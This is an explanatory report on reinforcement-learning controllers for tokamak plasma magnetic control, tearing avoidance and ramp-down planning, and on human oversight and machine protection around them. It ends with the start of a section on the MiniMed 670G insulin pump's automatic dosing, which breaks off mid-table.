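Building staff often have time to check whether a learned controller's odd choice was a mistake, because a room takes minutes or hours to warm up, but a tokamak plasma can go out of control within milliseconds. Researchers on at least four tokamaks have still let policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL) command the magnets directly, for a tenth of a second to a few seconds at a time.

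### Why a tall plasma needs fast feedback

A tokamak holds a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. One set of magnet coils and a large current through the plasma create the field that confines it. Other coils push and pull on the ring to set its position and shape. Magnetic control mostly means choosing the voltages on these coils.

Today's tokamaks run in separate discharges, or "shots". *Tokamak Operations* (Rimini, 2026) describes the stages of a shot: starting the plasma, raising its current, holding it steady for the main experiment, and bringing the current down again. At TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, an experiment lasts one or two seconds.

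A plasma that is taller than it is wide keeps its heat better. But the coils that stretch it also make its vertical position unstable. If the plasma drifts upward, the upward pull on it gets stronger, and it drifts faster. The displacement grows roughly as

z(t) = z₀ × e^(γt),

where z₀ is the initial displacement and γ is the growth rate. In one TCV experiment γ was about 1,400 per second. Without correction, a drift of one millimeter would have become a centimeter in about 1.6 milliseconds. A person takes around 200 milliseconds to react to anything.

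A control failure can cause a disruption, a sudden and complete loss of the plasma. Rimini, who heads tokamak operations at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, says this took a few milliseconds at JET, a large tokamak in England that has since closed. Disruptions there put forces of about 500 tonnes on the vessel and could roll it by half a centimeter and melt parts of the wall. The risk of damage is modest on smaller machines, which is one reason experiments with new controllers tend to start there.

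### How conventional control works

No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly. Sensors around the vessel measure magnetic fields, and software searches for the plasma that best fits the readings while satisfying the balance of forces. This is called equilibrium reconstruction. A conventional controller then combines several parts:

1. Engineers calculate in advance the coil currents that should produce the planned shape.
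2. Separate PID loops correct the plasma's vertical position, its radial position and its current.
3. An outer loop compares the reconstructed shape with the target and adjusts the coil currents.

At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the shape loop runs 4,000 times a second and the vertical loop runs 20,000 times a second. The vertical loop uses a simple combination of sensor readings instead of a full reconstruction. The control system adds the two loops' commands together.

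These controllers usually work well, but they are laborious to design. Engineers have to make sure that the loops don't interfere with each other and retune them when the target shape changes. Learned control is expected mainly to save engineers' time here, rather than energy as in the data centers, which matters on a research machine whose users keep asking for new shapes.

### One network for 19 coils

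Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced all of these loops on TCV with one neural network. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs the machine. Every 100 microseconds, the network took in 92 magnetic and coil-current readings and the control targets, and produced a voltage command for each of 19 coils without a separate step to reconstruct the plasma's shape. It had to be small enough to run in 50 microseconds, because only half of each cycle was available for the calculation.

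The team trained the policy entirely in a physics-based simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel. Training usually took one to three days. They used domain randomization, varying the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between simulated shots, and modeled the delays and noise in TCV's sensors and power supplies. They then froze the network's weights and ran it on the real machine without further tuning.

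The reward measured how close the plasma was to its targets. Each aim, such as the right current or the right shape, received a score between 0 and 1, and a formula combined the scores in a way that emphasized the worst one. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one version of it:

combined score = Σ w x e^(αx) / Σ w e^(αx),

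where x is a score, w is its weight and α is a negative number. With equal weights and α at −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, while their average is 0.6. A policy therefore couldn't earn much by holding the current perfectly and letting the shape drift.

Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they discouraged the policy from entering them by lowering the reward or by ending the simulated shot with a large penalty. They trained the policy to stay within coil current limits in the same way. They also used this method to work around a fault in TCV's power supplies. When a coil's current changed direction and the controller commanded too little voltage, the supply could get stuck at zero output. The team marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to use higher voltages when it had to cross zero.

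Like the penalties in the Chinese data center, these applied only during training and couldn't block a bad command during a shot.

### What the policy achieved on TCV

A conventional controller started every shot and held the plasma's position and current. At a time chosen in advance, it handed all 19 coils to the learned policy. In the basic test this happened 0.087 seconds into the shot. The policy then raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm, changed its boundary and brought the current partway down for a safe shutdown. Other tests produced shapes that physicists want to study:

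| Test | Typical shape error |
|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma (1.9 times as high as wide) | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a backward D) | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (spreads the exhaust over several places) | 0.65 cm |

ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. The errors are root-mean-square distances between the target and the boundary the team reconstructed after the shot. All are within the 2 cm the team considered reasonable, but the reconstruction is typically accurate to about 1 cm, so the difference between 0.65 cm and 0.75 cm means little.

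The team also kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. They think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a lot of design work. With RL, they changed the simulated starting conditions and wrote a new reward.

When the team trained a policy to hold only the plasma's position and current, leaving its shape unspecified, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution, but an operator who wanted a tall plasma would have had to include that shape in the goal.

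Degrave and colleagues report that some quantities, including the plasma's elongation, settled slightly away from their targets. They don't give a success rate, and their closest thing to a repeatability test is two shots in which the same policy performed similarly before the extra heating came on. They warn that their training doesn't guarantee a policy will avoid disruptions. For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

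### Better in simulation, not always on the machine

Tracey and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the first experiment, tried to fix the problems that they thought were limiting the use of RL in fusion. One was the steady error. The original network responded only to the latest readings and had no record of how long an error had lasted. PID control solves this with its accumulated term. Tracey and colleagues gave the network the average error in plasma current since the start of control:

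average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) / t.

This considerably reduced the steady error in the current, at the price of slightly larger shape errors. They tested it only in simulation.

Training time was the second problem. Simulating one second of plasma took about five hours, and a policy had to get through the early part of a shot before it could practice the harder part. The team split the shot into three pieces and started some simulators from the later ones. This cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10. A policy trained this way ran on TCV as expected, with no apparent problems where the pieces joined.

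They also made the reward stricter, so that the policy had to be more accurate to score well. For this change they compared simulated and real results:

| Task | Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a steady shape | Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| | Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| | Updated, with stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Place the snowflake's X-points | Original | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
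| | Updated, with stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

An X-point is a place where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Training with the stricter reward halved the simulated error for the steady shape, but the error on TCV was larger, at 0.86 cm compared with 0.70 cm. Each TCV figure comes from a single shot, so the difference could be chance. The team suspects that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy performed less well there.

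The snowflake shot was more accurate than its predecessor until 0.58 seconds after the handover, when the plasma began to oscillate up and down and then disrupted. The table's 1.74 cm covers only the time before the oscillation, so an operator comparing the two policies by accuracy alone would have chosen the one whose plasma disrupted.

### Trials on three other tokamaks

Teams at DIII-D and at two Chinese tokamaks, HL-3 and EAST, have since tested their own policies, keeping different amounts of the conventional control system.

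| | DIII-D | HL-3 | EAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy received | Raw magnetic readings | Shape estimated by another neural network | Errors from the usual reconstruction |
| Coils it commanded | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Commands per second | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest control described | 3 seconds | 0.4 seconds | To the end of the shot |

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested four policies at DIII-D. Several of the researchers work for Next Step Fusion, a company that helped fund the research and presumably hopes to sell such controllers. As on TCV, the policies converted magnetic readings directly into commands. Commands had to be between −10 and +10, corresponding to 0–100% of the power supply's voltage. This limited their size but not how abruptly they could change.

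The team tested the policies at the end of shots, so that a failure wouldn't spoil other scientists' experiments. In the first test, the policy had control for half a second, with the conventional fast vertical loop left on to help. In the next shot, the policy had control for three seconds, and the team turned the vertical loop off after the first second. Control was no worse without the loop, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended, partly because the heating was stronger than in the shot used for training.

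The two later policies did better, keeping the boundary within about 1.5 cm of the target and the plasma's center within 1 cm, even when the heating changed. The vertical position of the X-point was off by as much as 4 cm, which the team attributes mostly to differences between the simulator and the real plasma. These error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of RL control in each of 11 shots, so they leave out the period just after the handover.

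Subbotin and colleagues don't report any shot that ended early, but they also don't say that none did. Even 11 independent shots without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%. A rate that high may be acceptable in a small experiment, but not in a machine that a disruption could damage.

### HL-3 and the risk of handing control back

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*, trained their policy in a neural-network simulator built from the records of 832 past shots. The simulator ran so much faster than a physics simulator that training took 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

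On the HL-3 tokamak, software cut off any voltage command that differed from the previous one by more than 20 volts. This was a real safety layer because it applied to every command during the shot. During each handover between the PID controller and the learned policy, the coils received a weighted mix of both controllers' commands for 10 milliseconds, later increased to 30.

In the first set of trials, the team limited the policy to 100 milliseconds for safety. The policy lasted the full time, but the plasma frequently disrupted after the PID controller took over again. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the conventional system, whose fast vertical control was still under development and couldn't suppress the disturbance. Once the fast vertical control worked reliably, they ran the same policy in three shots, for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, with no disruptions.

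Switching back to the old controller is the safe choice in a chiller plant, but it was the dangerous step here. A fallback controller has to be able to take over the plasma in whatever state the policy leaves it. Wu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they changed both the length of the transition and the vertical control, and three shots are too few to tell which change mattered more.

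### The EAST shot that machine protection ended

EAST's superconducting coils sit far from the plasma and respond slowly. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, a paper for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, Wang and Wang describe a policy that replaced the PID part of the shape controller. The usual reconstruction still supplied the errors, and a separate system still ran the fast coils. Because magnetic fields take more than 20 milliseconds to pass fully through the vessel wall, the policy also received the previous 20 sets of errors.

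A PID controller ran the first three seconds of the shot. The policy then took over and quickly reduced the errors that its reward penalized. After 2.06 seconds, the current in one coil passed its safety limit of 12,500 amperes, and the protection system ended the shot. The policy had been keeping those errors low, but its training hadn't prepared it for the current limit.

Wang and Wang responded by changing the policy's inputs. In one version they rescaled the error at the X-point, and the shot lasted until the final ramp-down, when another coil exceeded its limit. In a second version they filtered that error so that the policy responded mainly to rapid changes, and the shot ran to the end. Such a filter hides steady errors, so the policy would no longer keep raising a coil's current to correct them. That probably explains both why the shot lasted and why its X-point error was more than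 three times as large as in the first shot. Wang and Wang call the change provisional.

They also say that the policy tracked the shape more accurately than PID control, but their table of results contains only RL shots.

### Machine protection as a separate system

Like the interlocks on a chiller, EAST's protection system worked the same way whichever controller was in charge. Rimini describes several layers of this kind:

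1. The plasma control system runs the shot and steers away from known limits.
2. If something goes wrong, exception handling tries to return the plasma to its planned course.
3. If that isn't possible, it brings the plasma to a soft landing.
4. Hardwired interlocks stop equipment, and a mitigation system reduces the damage from a disruption.
5. Nuclear safety systems act separately from all of these.

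The RL policies worked only in the first layer. Rimini thinks software in that layer can be fairly flexible, as long as engineers still check it rigorously, and that the most critical layers need safer hardware. Rimini is more skeptical about using AI for safety-critical functions and magnet protection than for ordinary plasma control.

Machine protection makes it easier for operators to allow an experiment, because they don't have to trust the policy to prevent damage. But protection can't make the policy useful, since a physicist who needed five seconds of steady plasma on EAST would still have lost the shot after two seconds.

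*Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a short account of the DIII-D work by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, suggests another link between the two systems. Since the team chooses the range of plasma conditions for training, the machine could treat anything outside that range as a failure and automatically start its protection procedures. If applied strictly, this rule would also stop some shots that would have gone well. It would have ended one in which a policy trained on a plasma with only brief, weak heating still held a strongly heated one, though less accurately.

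### Approval before the shot, review after it

Tokamak operators can't supervise these policies the way Google's operators supervised a cooling plant. A person needs about a quarter of a second to notice a problem and press a button, and in that time the TCV policy issued about 2,500 sets of commands. HL-3's first trials lasted less time than that. Operators can still stop a long shot, but they can't correct a bad command.

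They therefore make their decisions between shots. At JET, a session leader programmed each shot and was what Rimini calls the "first line of defense". An engineer in charge, who didn't have to be an expert in plasma physics, was ultimately responsible for the safety of the machine and the staff. Rimini describes these roles as part of running any JET experiment, not as a way to approve AI. A learned policy would still have to satisfy people in similar positions.

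Operators would have some useful things to check. The TCV policies were fixed during a shot and had no randomness, so the same readings always produced the same commands. The team tested every policy in simulation and automatically checked that it would always finish its calculation in time. After the shot, they reconstructed the plasma's shape and compared it with the target. Wu and colleagues also replayed the policy's commands through their simulator to see whether the simulator would have predicted what the plasma did.

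But the simulation is the weakest part of this evidence. The stricter reward did better in simulation but worse on TCV, and Wang and Wang got no warning from their simulation about the coil current. The teams seem to have understood this weakness, because they also limited the damage a failure could do. They ran the policies late in the shot, kept the first trials short and left other controllers on until they had seen some results. This is a staged release in which the operators hand over time to the policies.

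Faster training could leave less time for this kind of review. Wu and colleagues note that ITER should be able to start a new shot 30 minutes after the last, and that their method could train a new policy in that time. Training for 22 minutes would leave the people responsible about eight minutes to check the policy.

The short trials are weak evidence that operators distrusted the policies. At HL-3, visiting scientists had already booked most of the shots, and the policy could take over only when their experiments had finished. The DIII-D team used the end of a shot for a similar reason. The responses to failure are more informative. After the EAST shot ended early, and after the disruptions at HL-3, the researchers made changes and got more shots, so somebody was evidently willing to let them try again. However, these accounts come from the people who built the policies, and none reports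 what the session leaders or machine engineers thought.

### Still an experiment

None of these teams describes RL as the normal way to control its machine's magnets. Tracey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RL's drawbacks had limited its use, and Wang and Wang still describe routine operation as a hope. Rimini, speaking in June 2026, called the TCV work a "capability demonstration".

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) extend the approach to a more compact kind of tokamak. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) addresses control when only some sensors are available. This could matter in a power plant, where Rimini expects sensors to be fewer, further from the plasma and noisier.

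Other teams use neural networks differently. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on the UK's MAST Upgrade tokamak in which networks calculated the combinations of coil currents used to adjust the plasma's shape. ISSSource's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton have tested a broader framework called PACMAN in five experiments, with people setting the goals and software making the split-second decisions.

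Experiments like these will probably be harder to run on the next generation of tokamaks. Rimini expects more use of AI in their control systems, but also more checking before each shot and less freedom to try things, because a disruption could do much more damage. A team that wants to run a learned policy on such a machine will need a long record of shots without a disruption, and so far the published trials total only a few dozen shots on four machines.

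## Avoiding tearing instabilities and planning tokamak shutdowns

Learned software can help run a tokamak without commanding its coils. On DIII-D, an RL policy chose the plasma's heating and shape during the shot, and conventional controllers worked out the coil currents. On TCV, RL produced a complete plan for shutting the plasma down, which engineers programmed into the machine in advance. Conventional controllers ran the fast control loops in both cases, but operators could check the whole TCV plan before the shot, whereas on DIII-D they could check only the policy beforehand, not the choices it would make.

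### How a tear ends a shot

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring on nested surfaces. On some surfaces, a line closes on itself after a few turns. The most troublesome of these here is the surface where a line goes around the ring twice the long way for each turn the short way. Because plasma has some electrical resistance, field lines there can break and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands. Physicists call the growth of these islands a tearing instability.

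Islands let heat leak out of the plasma. High pressure makes them more likely because it drives part of the plasma's own current, and an island can disturb that current in a way that helps the island grow. Operators who want more fusion power therefore have to work closer to the point where the plasma tears.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, call tearing the leading cause of disruptions. The conditions planned for ITER are especially prone to it because the surface where tearing occurs is close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly. A magnetic island can then easily stop rotating and lock in place, which often leads to a disruption. Suppressing a tear at that point is often too late, so the Princeton-led team tried to keep it from forming.

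### A policy trained to stay below a risk threshold

The team first trained a neural network on past DIII-D shots, using magnetic sensor records to mark when the plasma had torn. Its inputs were measurements from across the plasma, such as temperature, density and rotation, along with the heating and shape settings. It predicted the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of a tear at that time, called "tearability" and scored between 0 and 1.

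This network then served as the simulator for RL. At each training step, the software drew a set of real measurements from the records, the policy chose an action, and the network predicted the result. The reward was

reward = predicted pressure, if tearability < k; otherwise k − tearability.

Pressure is normalized and was around 2 in these experiments. If the threshold k is 0.5, a predicted pressure of 2.3 with a tearability of 0.45 gives a reward of 2.3. If the tearability rises to 0.55, the reward drops to −0.05. The policy therefore learned to prioritize keeping tearability below the threshold over raising the pressure. The team could make it more cautious by training it with a lower k.

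During a shot, the policy could change only the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and how strongly the upper part of the plasma's cross-section resembled a D. The team limited both to ranges suited to ITER-like experiments on DIII-D. The ordinary control system turned these choices into coil currents and a power level for each of eight beams. It also enforced a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in H-mode, a state in which it holds heat much better. The team had not included this minimum in training.

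The researchers also adjusted the policy during development. Kim told Nuclear Engineering International that some of the changes it called for were too rapid, so the team smoothed them to suit the tokamak.

### Four shots under the learned policy

Seo and colleagues describe four shots with the policy in control and two for comparison.

| Controller | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Pressure target of 1.7 | Stable |
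| Conventional | Pressure target of 2.3 | Tear at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Learned | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| Learned | k = 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end of the main phase |
| Learned | k = 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end, with tearability around 0.7 |
| Learned | Extra radio-frequency heating | Unrelated loss of current control at 3.1 seconds, later disruption |

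The most cautious policy, with k at 0.2, lost its plasma. It kept cutting the beam power, often to the minimum, so when the predicted risk rose sharply, the control system couldn't carry out the further cut it requested. Seo and colleagues attribute the failure to this minimum. That is plausible, but they also note that lowering the pressure can itself cause a tear in some conditions, so a further cut might not have saved the shot. The minimum was a reasonable limit, as were many of the limits that sometimes left BCOOLER without a legal action, but a policy needs to train with the same limits it will face on the machine.

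In the paper, the model's warning came 300 milliseconds before the disruption in the k = 0.2 shot, where avoidance failed. Nuclear Engineering International, however, reported that the model could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead and that this was enough time to avoid it. A later analysis found that the model could have given about 200 milliseconds of warning in the conventional shot that tore.

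One shot per threshold is too few to show that 0.5 is the best setting. Even if half of such shots disrupted, two in a row would survive a quarter of the time. Seo and colleagues add that all but one of the session's earlier shots disrupted, whereas only two did after the policy was in use. But the earlier group includes shots that tore before the policy took over, which makes the contrast look stronger than it was.

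They also argue that each shot should count for more than one data point because it contains many control decisions. This is fair when testing whether the policy responds as it was trained to, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often plasmas disrupt, because each shot can disrupt only once.

Another weakness is that the same network was used to train and evaluate the policy. In a test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the network predicted that the policy would reduce tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones. If the network's predictions are wrong for some kind of plasma, the same error will affect both the policy and its score. The two shots that lasted are better evidence because their outcomes were observed in real plasma, not predicted by the network.

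### A learned warning with a handwritten response

In a later DIII-D experiment, the Princeton group used machine learning only to predict tears. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictor, which the group trained on 6,050 shots, 1,476 of which had torn. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple rule for responding to its predictions. When the predicted probability of a tear passed 10%, one microwave source turned toward the surface at risk. A second source followed at 20%, and so on. An operator can read this rule and change the thresholds without retraining the predictor.

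The predictor was right in nine of 11 shots. Both misses came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability set off the tear. In the last three shots, the predictor forecast a tear, the microwaves moved, and the plasma didn't tear, although the same conditions had been unstable earlier in the session.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues also wanted to know why the predictor raised an alarm, because they think opaque models will be hard to trust in a power plant. They used Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. The main contributors were the plasma's core temperature and how sharply its rotation peaked at the core. But they did this analysis after the experiment, on a second model with fewer inputs than the one used on the machine. It may help physicists understand tearing, but it doesn't show an operator why the live model raised an alarm.

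Rothstein and colleagues built the predictor into PACMAN, their framework for learned controllers on DIII-D. If a controller's essential data are missing or faulty, the controller does nothing. If two controllers send conflicting commands, the software sends neither and informs the operators. It also keeps every command between a minimum and a maximum. The team acknowledges that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggests that a future version could shut the plasma down instead. However, a shutdown can also cause a disruption.

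### Why switching off a plasma is hard

Operators end a shot by gradually lowering the plasma's current and stored energy, which they call a ramp-down. The plasma can get closer to several limits on the way. One is a density limit, which physicists track with the Greenwald fraction:

fraction = density × π × (plasma radius)² / current.

The radius is half the plasma's width, and trouble becomes likely as the fraction approaches 1. If a plasma starts at 0.6 and its current halves before any particles escape, the fraction rises to 1.2, assuming the plasma's size stays the same. Lowering the current slowly gives particles time to leave, but also keeps the plasma at high energy for longer. Meanwhile, the plasma's shape changes, which can make its vertical position harder to control, and the plasma may drop out of H-mode at a time that is hard to predict.

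During a record-breaking campaign at JET, most disruptions came in the termination phase. In one type of experiment, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* to argue for a quick way to redesign ramp-downs whenever a machine moves to higher performance.

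### Planning with a model learned from 311 pulses

Their model combines physics with neural networks. For the stored energy W, its main equation is

rate of change of W = heating − radiation − W/τ,

where τ measures how long the plasma holds its heat. A standard type of formula, with coefficients fitted to TCV data, gives τ, and a neural network can adjust it by up to 25% either way. Because the physics supplies the structure, the team could train the model on 311 pulses. Only five were in the high-performance range they cared about, and none of those five had a complete ramp-down. Earlier models without such structure often needed thousands of shots.

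The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for RL. The training software varied the starting conditions and the plasma's behavior, and rewarded plans that reached a low current and energy quickly. According to a preprint of the paper, the team penalized a plan for breaking a limit only if the chance of doing so was above 5%, because trying to avoid every possible violation would have made the ramp-downs too slow.

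The result was a schedule for the plasma's current, size, height and beam heating. Engineers entered it into TCV's control system by hand, and the conventional controllers followed it.

### Nine shots, and predictions made in advance

The team tested learned plans in nine shots, after two with an unoptimized ramp-down.

| Shots | Starting current | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 kA | Unoptimized | Disrupted at about 80 kA |
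| 1 | 140 kA | First learned plan | Reached its goal, then disrupted |
| 2 | 140 kA | Learned | Used to fix an old software fault |
| 1 | 140 kA | Learned | Disrupted after losing vertical control |
| 3 | 140 kA | Revised to tolerate position errors | Ended at low current and energy |
| 2 | 170 kA | Learned, with no earlier ramp-downs of this kind | Ended below the 40 kA goal |

The failure of vertical control led to the most useful revision. The plasma had drifted slightly from its planned distance to the inner wall, and this small error made it about ten times more unstable. The team added such errors to the training, and in a later shot a similar drift had little effect on the plasma's stability.

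The last two shots were a "predict-first" test. Before each one, the team used the model to predict a range for the stored energy, density and other quantities during the ramp-down. Predicting first meant they couldn't adjust the model to fit the result, perhaps without realizing it. The 20% increase in current also took the model slightly beyond its data.

One of the two shots stayed largely within the predicted range, although the plasma's shape was off and it left H-mode earlier than expected. In the other, part of the beam heating failed and a tearing instability was already present when the ramp-down began. That plasma deviated further from the prediction but still shut down safely. The first shot is therefore one successful test of the model, and the second suggests that the plan had some margin for unplanned events.

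Stored energy at the end of the learned ramp-downs was significantly lower than in the team's comparison shots. The improvement in current was significant only when the team excluded the two shots spent on the software fault. Allen Wang, who led the work, told MIT's news office that "we had statistical confidence that we made things better" (Chu, 2025, *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*). The paper presents the results more cautiously, noting that the samples are small and that a tokamak's behavior drifts over time. The team also retrained the model between sessions, so the nine shots did not all test the same version.

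### A plan to read, or a policy that can react

The difference between the two systems comes down to their inputs. The TCV plan gives an action for each moment, while the DIII-D policy gives an action for each set of measurements:

plan: action = π(time)  policy: action = π(measurements).

An operator can read the whole plan in advance and reject it, as with the timetables that Goldfeder and colleagues made from building policies. The operator can also test the plan in a slower, more accurate simulator first. The policy's actions depend on what the plasma does, so there is no list of them to approve in advance.

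The TCV plans were also fairly simple. They all cut the beam power quickly at first and then more slowly. Wang, Pau and colleagues think a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar plans. If so, operators could write the plans themselves with the simulator and still get much of the benefit.

But a fixed plan can't respond to surprises. When the beam heating failed on TCV, the schedule continued unchanged. When DIII-D lost control of the plasma current, the estimated tearability jumped above the threshold, and the learned policy brought it back down. The plasma still eventually disrupted because its current was too low.

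In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to ramp down simulated plasmas in SPARC, a tokamak under construction in the United States, and used it to generate a library of plans for different conditions. If physicists changed a limit, the policy could produce new plans within seconds, without retraining. Some plans broke the stricter limits, but a reviewer would see that before anyone used them. The machine would still need a reliable way to pick the right plan in an emergency, and the team has tested the approach only in simulation.

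### The stakes at ITER and SPARC

The risk of damage is modest on small tokamaks but will be higher on ITER and SPARC, which will run at much higher currents. TCV's last two test plasmas carried 170,000 amperes. According to Rimini, SPARC should reach 8.7 million amperes and ITER 15 million, or about 50 and 90 times as much. The forces on the machine grow with the current, as does the risk from runaway electrons, which can reach very high energies and damage the wall. In a disruption, much of the plasma's stored energy also reaches the wall as a burst of heat.

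Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. Wang, So and colleagues warn that disruptions could cause major delays, and that an unmitigated one could stop ARC, a proposed pilot power plant, for months or longer. Operators can inject gas to soften a disruption, but this is a last resort because it also puts considerable stress on the machine. The TCV team chose its goal of 40,000 amperes with ITER in mind. Physicists consider the end of an ITER plasma benign at 3 million amperes, which is roughly the same fraction of ITER's starting current as 40,000 amperes is of TCV's.

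The same danger limits the data available for training. The later DIII-D predictor learned from more than a thousand tears, far more than ITER could safely produce. Borrowing data from other machines may not be enough. Rimini notes that disruption prediction has transferred successfully from JET to DIII-D, but not from Germany's ASDEX Upgrade to JET, and that nobody has yet demonstrated it on a completely new machine. The TCV method needs much less data and suits a machine that raises its performance in small steps, but it has been tested on only one such step, on a machine where failure did little damage.

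Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC, has shown interest in learned planning. It helped fund the TCV research and employs one of the authors, and Chu reports that the researchers are working with the company on how to use such tools. Wang and Rea, in *ML-Driven Trajectory Design and Active Disruption Avoidance*, describe designing scenarios for SPARC, but their demonstrations of real-time avoidance are on existing machines such as TCV. None of this commits the company to letting a learned policy act during a SPARC shot.

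Researchers outside ITER have made most of the case for learned control there. Seo and colleagues present their controller as a step toward stable ITER plasmas, but they call the work a proof of concept. They also calculated that ITER's coils could produce the plasma shapes the controller used. Rimini, who doesn't speak for ITER, wants future systems to provide explanations and uncertainty estimates for their outputs. Rimini's June 2026 timetable put SPARC's first plasma in 2027 and ITER's in 2033, so neither machine's operators have had to decide whether to let a learned policy control a live plasma.

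## The MiniMed 670G: why many users turned automatic insulin dosing off

ITER's operators have years to decide whether to let a learned policy control a live plasma. People with type 1 diabetes have faced a similar decision about their insulin since 2017, when Medtronic began selling the MiniMed 670G. It was the first hybrid closed-loop system approved in the United States. It adjusted the wearer's background insulin automatically but left mealtime doses to the wearer. In some clinics, about a third of users stopped using the automatic dosing within a year. Most of the reasons they reported concerned the work of keeping the system running.

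### Why insulin is hard to dose

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells. People replace it with basal insulin, a small, steady supply that covers the body's needs overnight and between meals, and with boluses, larger doses taken for a meal or to bring down high glucose. Someone who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate would take a six-unit bolus for a 60-gram meal.

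Too little insulin lets glucose rise, and acids can build up in the blood until the person needs emergency treatment (diabetic ketoacidosis). Glucose falls too low (hypoglycemia) when there is too much insulin. Severe hypoglycemia can cause seizure, unconsciousness and, rarely, death, according to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US. Ketoacidosis usually takes hours to develop, but low glucose can leave a person unable to help themselves much sooner, possibly while asleep. A pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove insulin already under the skin, which keeps working for several hours.

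The sensor makes this harder because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which typically lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 10 minutes. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the sensor is 10 minutes behind, a normal reading of 90 mg/dL means the true value is already 70, the usual threshold for hypoglycemia.

### A PID controller that adapts very little

The FDA approved the 670G on September 28, 2016 for people aged 14 and over, and extended the approval to children aged 7 to 13 in June 2018. The sensor sent the pump a reading every five minutes. In Auto Mode, the pump used these readings to raise, lower or stop basal insulin, aiming for 120 mg/dL. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, wearers could temporarily raise the target to 150 for exercise. They still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, and when a fingerstick blood test was above 150, the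 pump could recommend a correction dose for them to accept or decline.

*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the 670G's algorithm as a PID controller, the same kind of feedback rule that runs a chiller. The error is the sensor reading minus the target. When glucose is 140 mg/dL and falling quickly, the proportional term increases the insulin dose, but the rate term reduces it.

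The 670G learned very little from data. According to flashcards on the study website Study Smart, a weaker source than Medtronic, the pump based its automatic dosing on the wearer's insulin use and glucose response from the current day and the previous two to six full days. This is a very simple form of adaptive control. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences with several such devices, reports that some were disappointed because they had thought the algorithm would "learn" faster.

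Wearers had little control over the automatic dosing. They could change the carbohydrate ratio and a few other settings, but not the standard target. A wearer who found Auto Mode slightly too aggressive couldn't permanently set a higher target, so turning it off was one of the few options left. Google's operators, by contrast, wrote the limits for their controller.

Wearers also had to trust the pump to change basal insulin every five minutes based on sensor readings they were told not to use for choosing their own doses. According to the labeling, fingerstick readings were more reliable for that. The arrangement was odd but defensible, since the pump's changes were small and had a maximum, but it made the frequent fingersticks essential.

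### How the pump left Auto Mode

The 670G had an intermediate state between automatic and manual control, called Safe Basal. In this state, the pump delivered insulin at a constant rate based on the wearer's past use and stopped responding to the sensor. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists five conditions that triggered it:

| Condition | What the wearer had to do |
|---|---|
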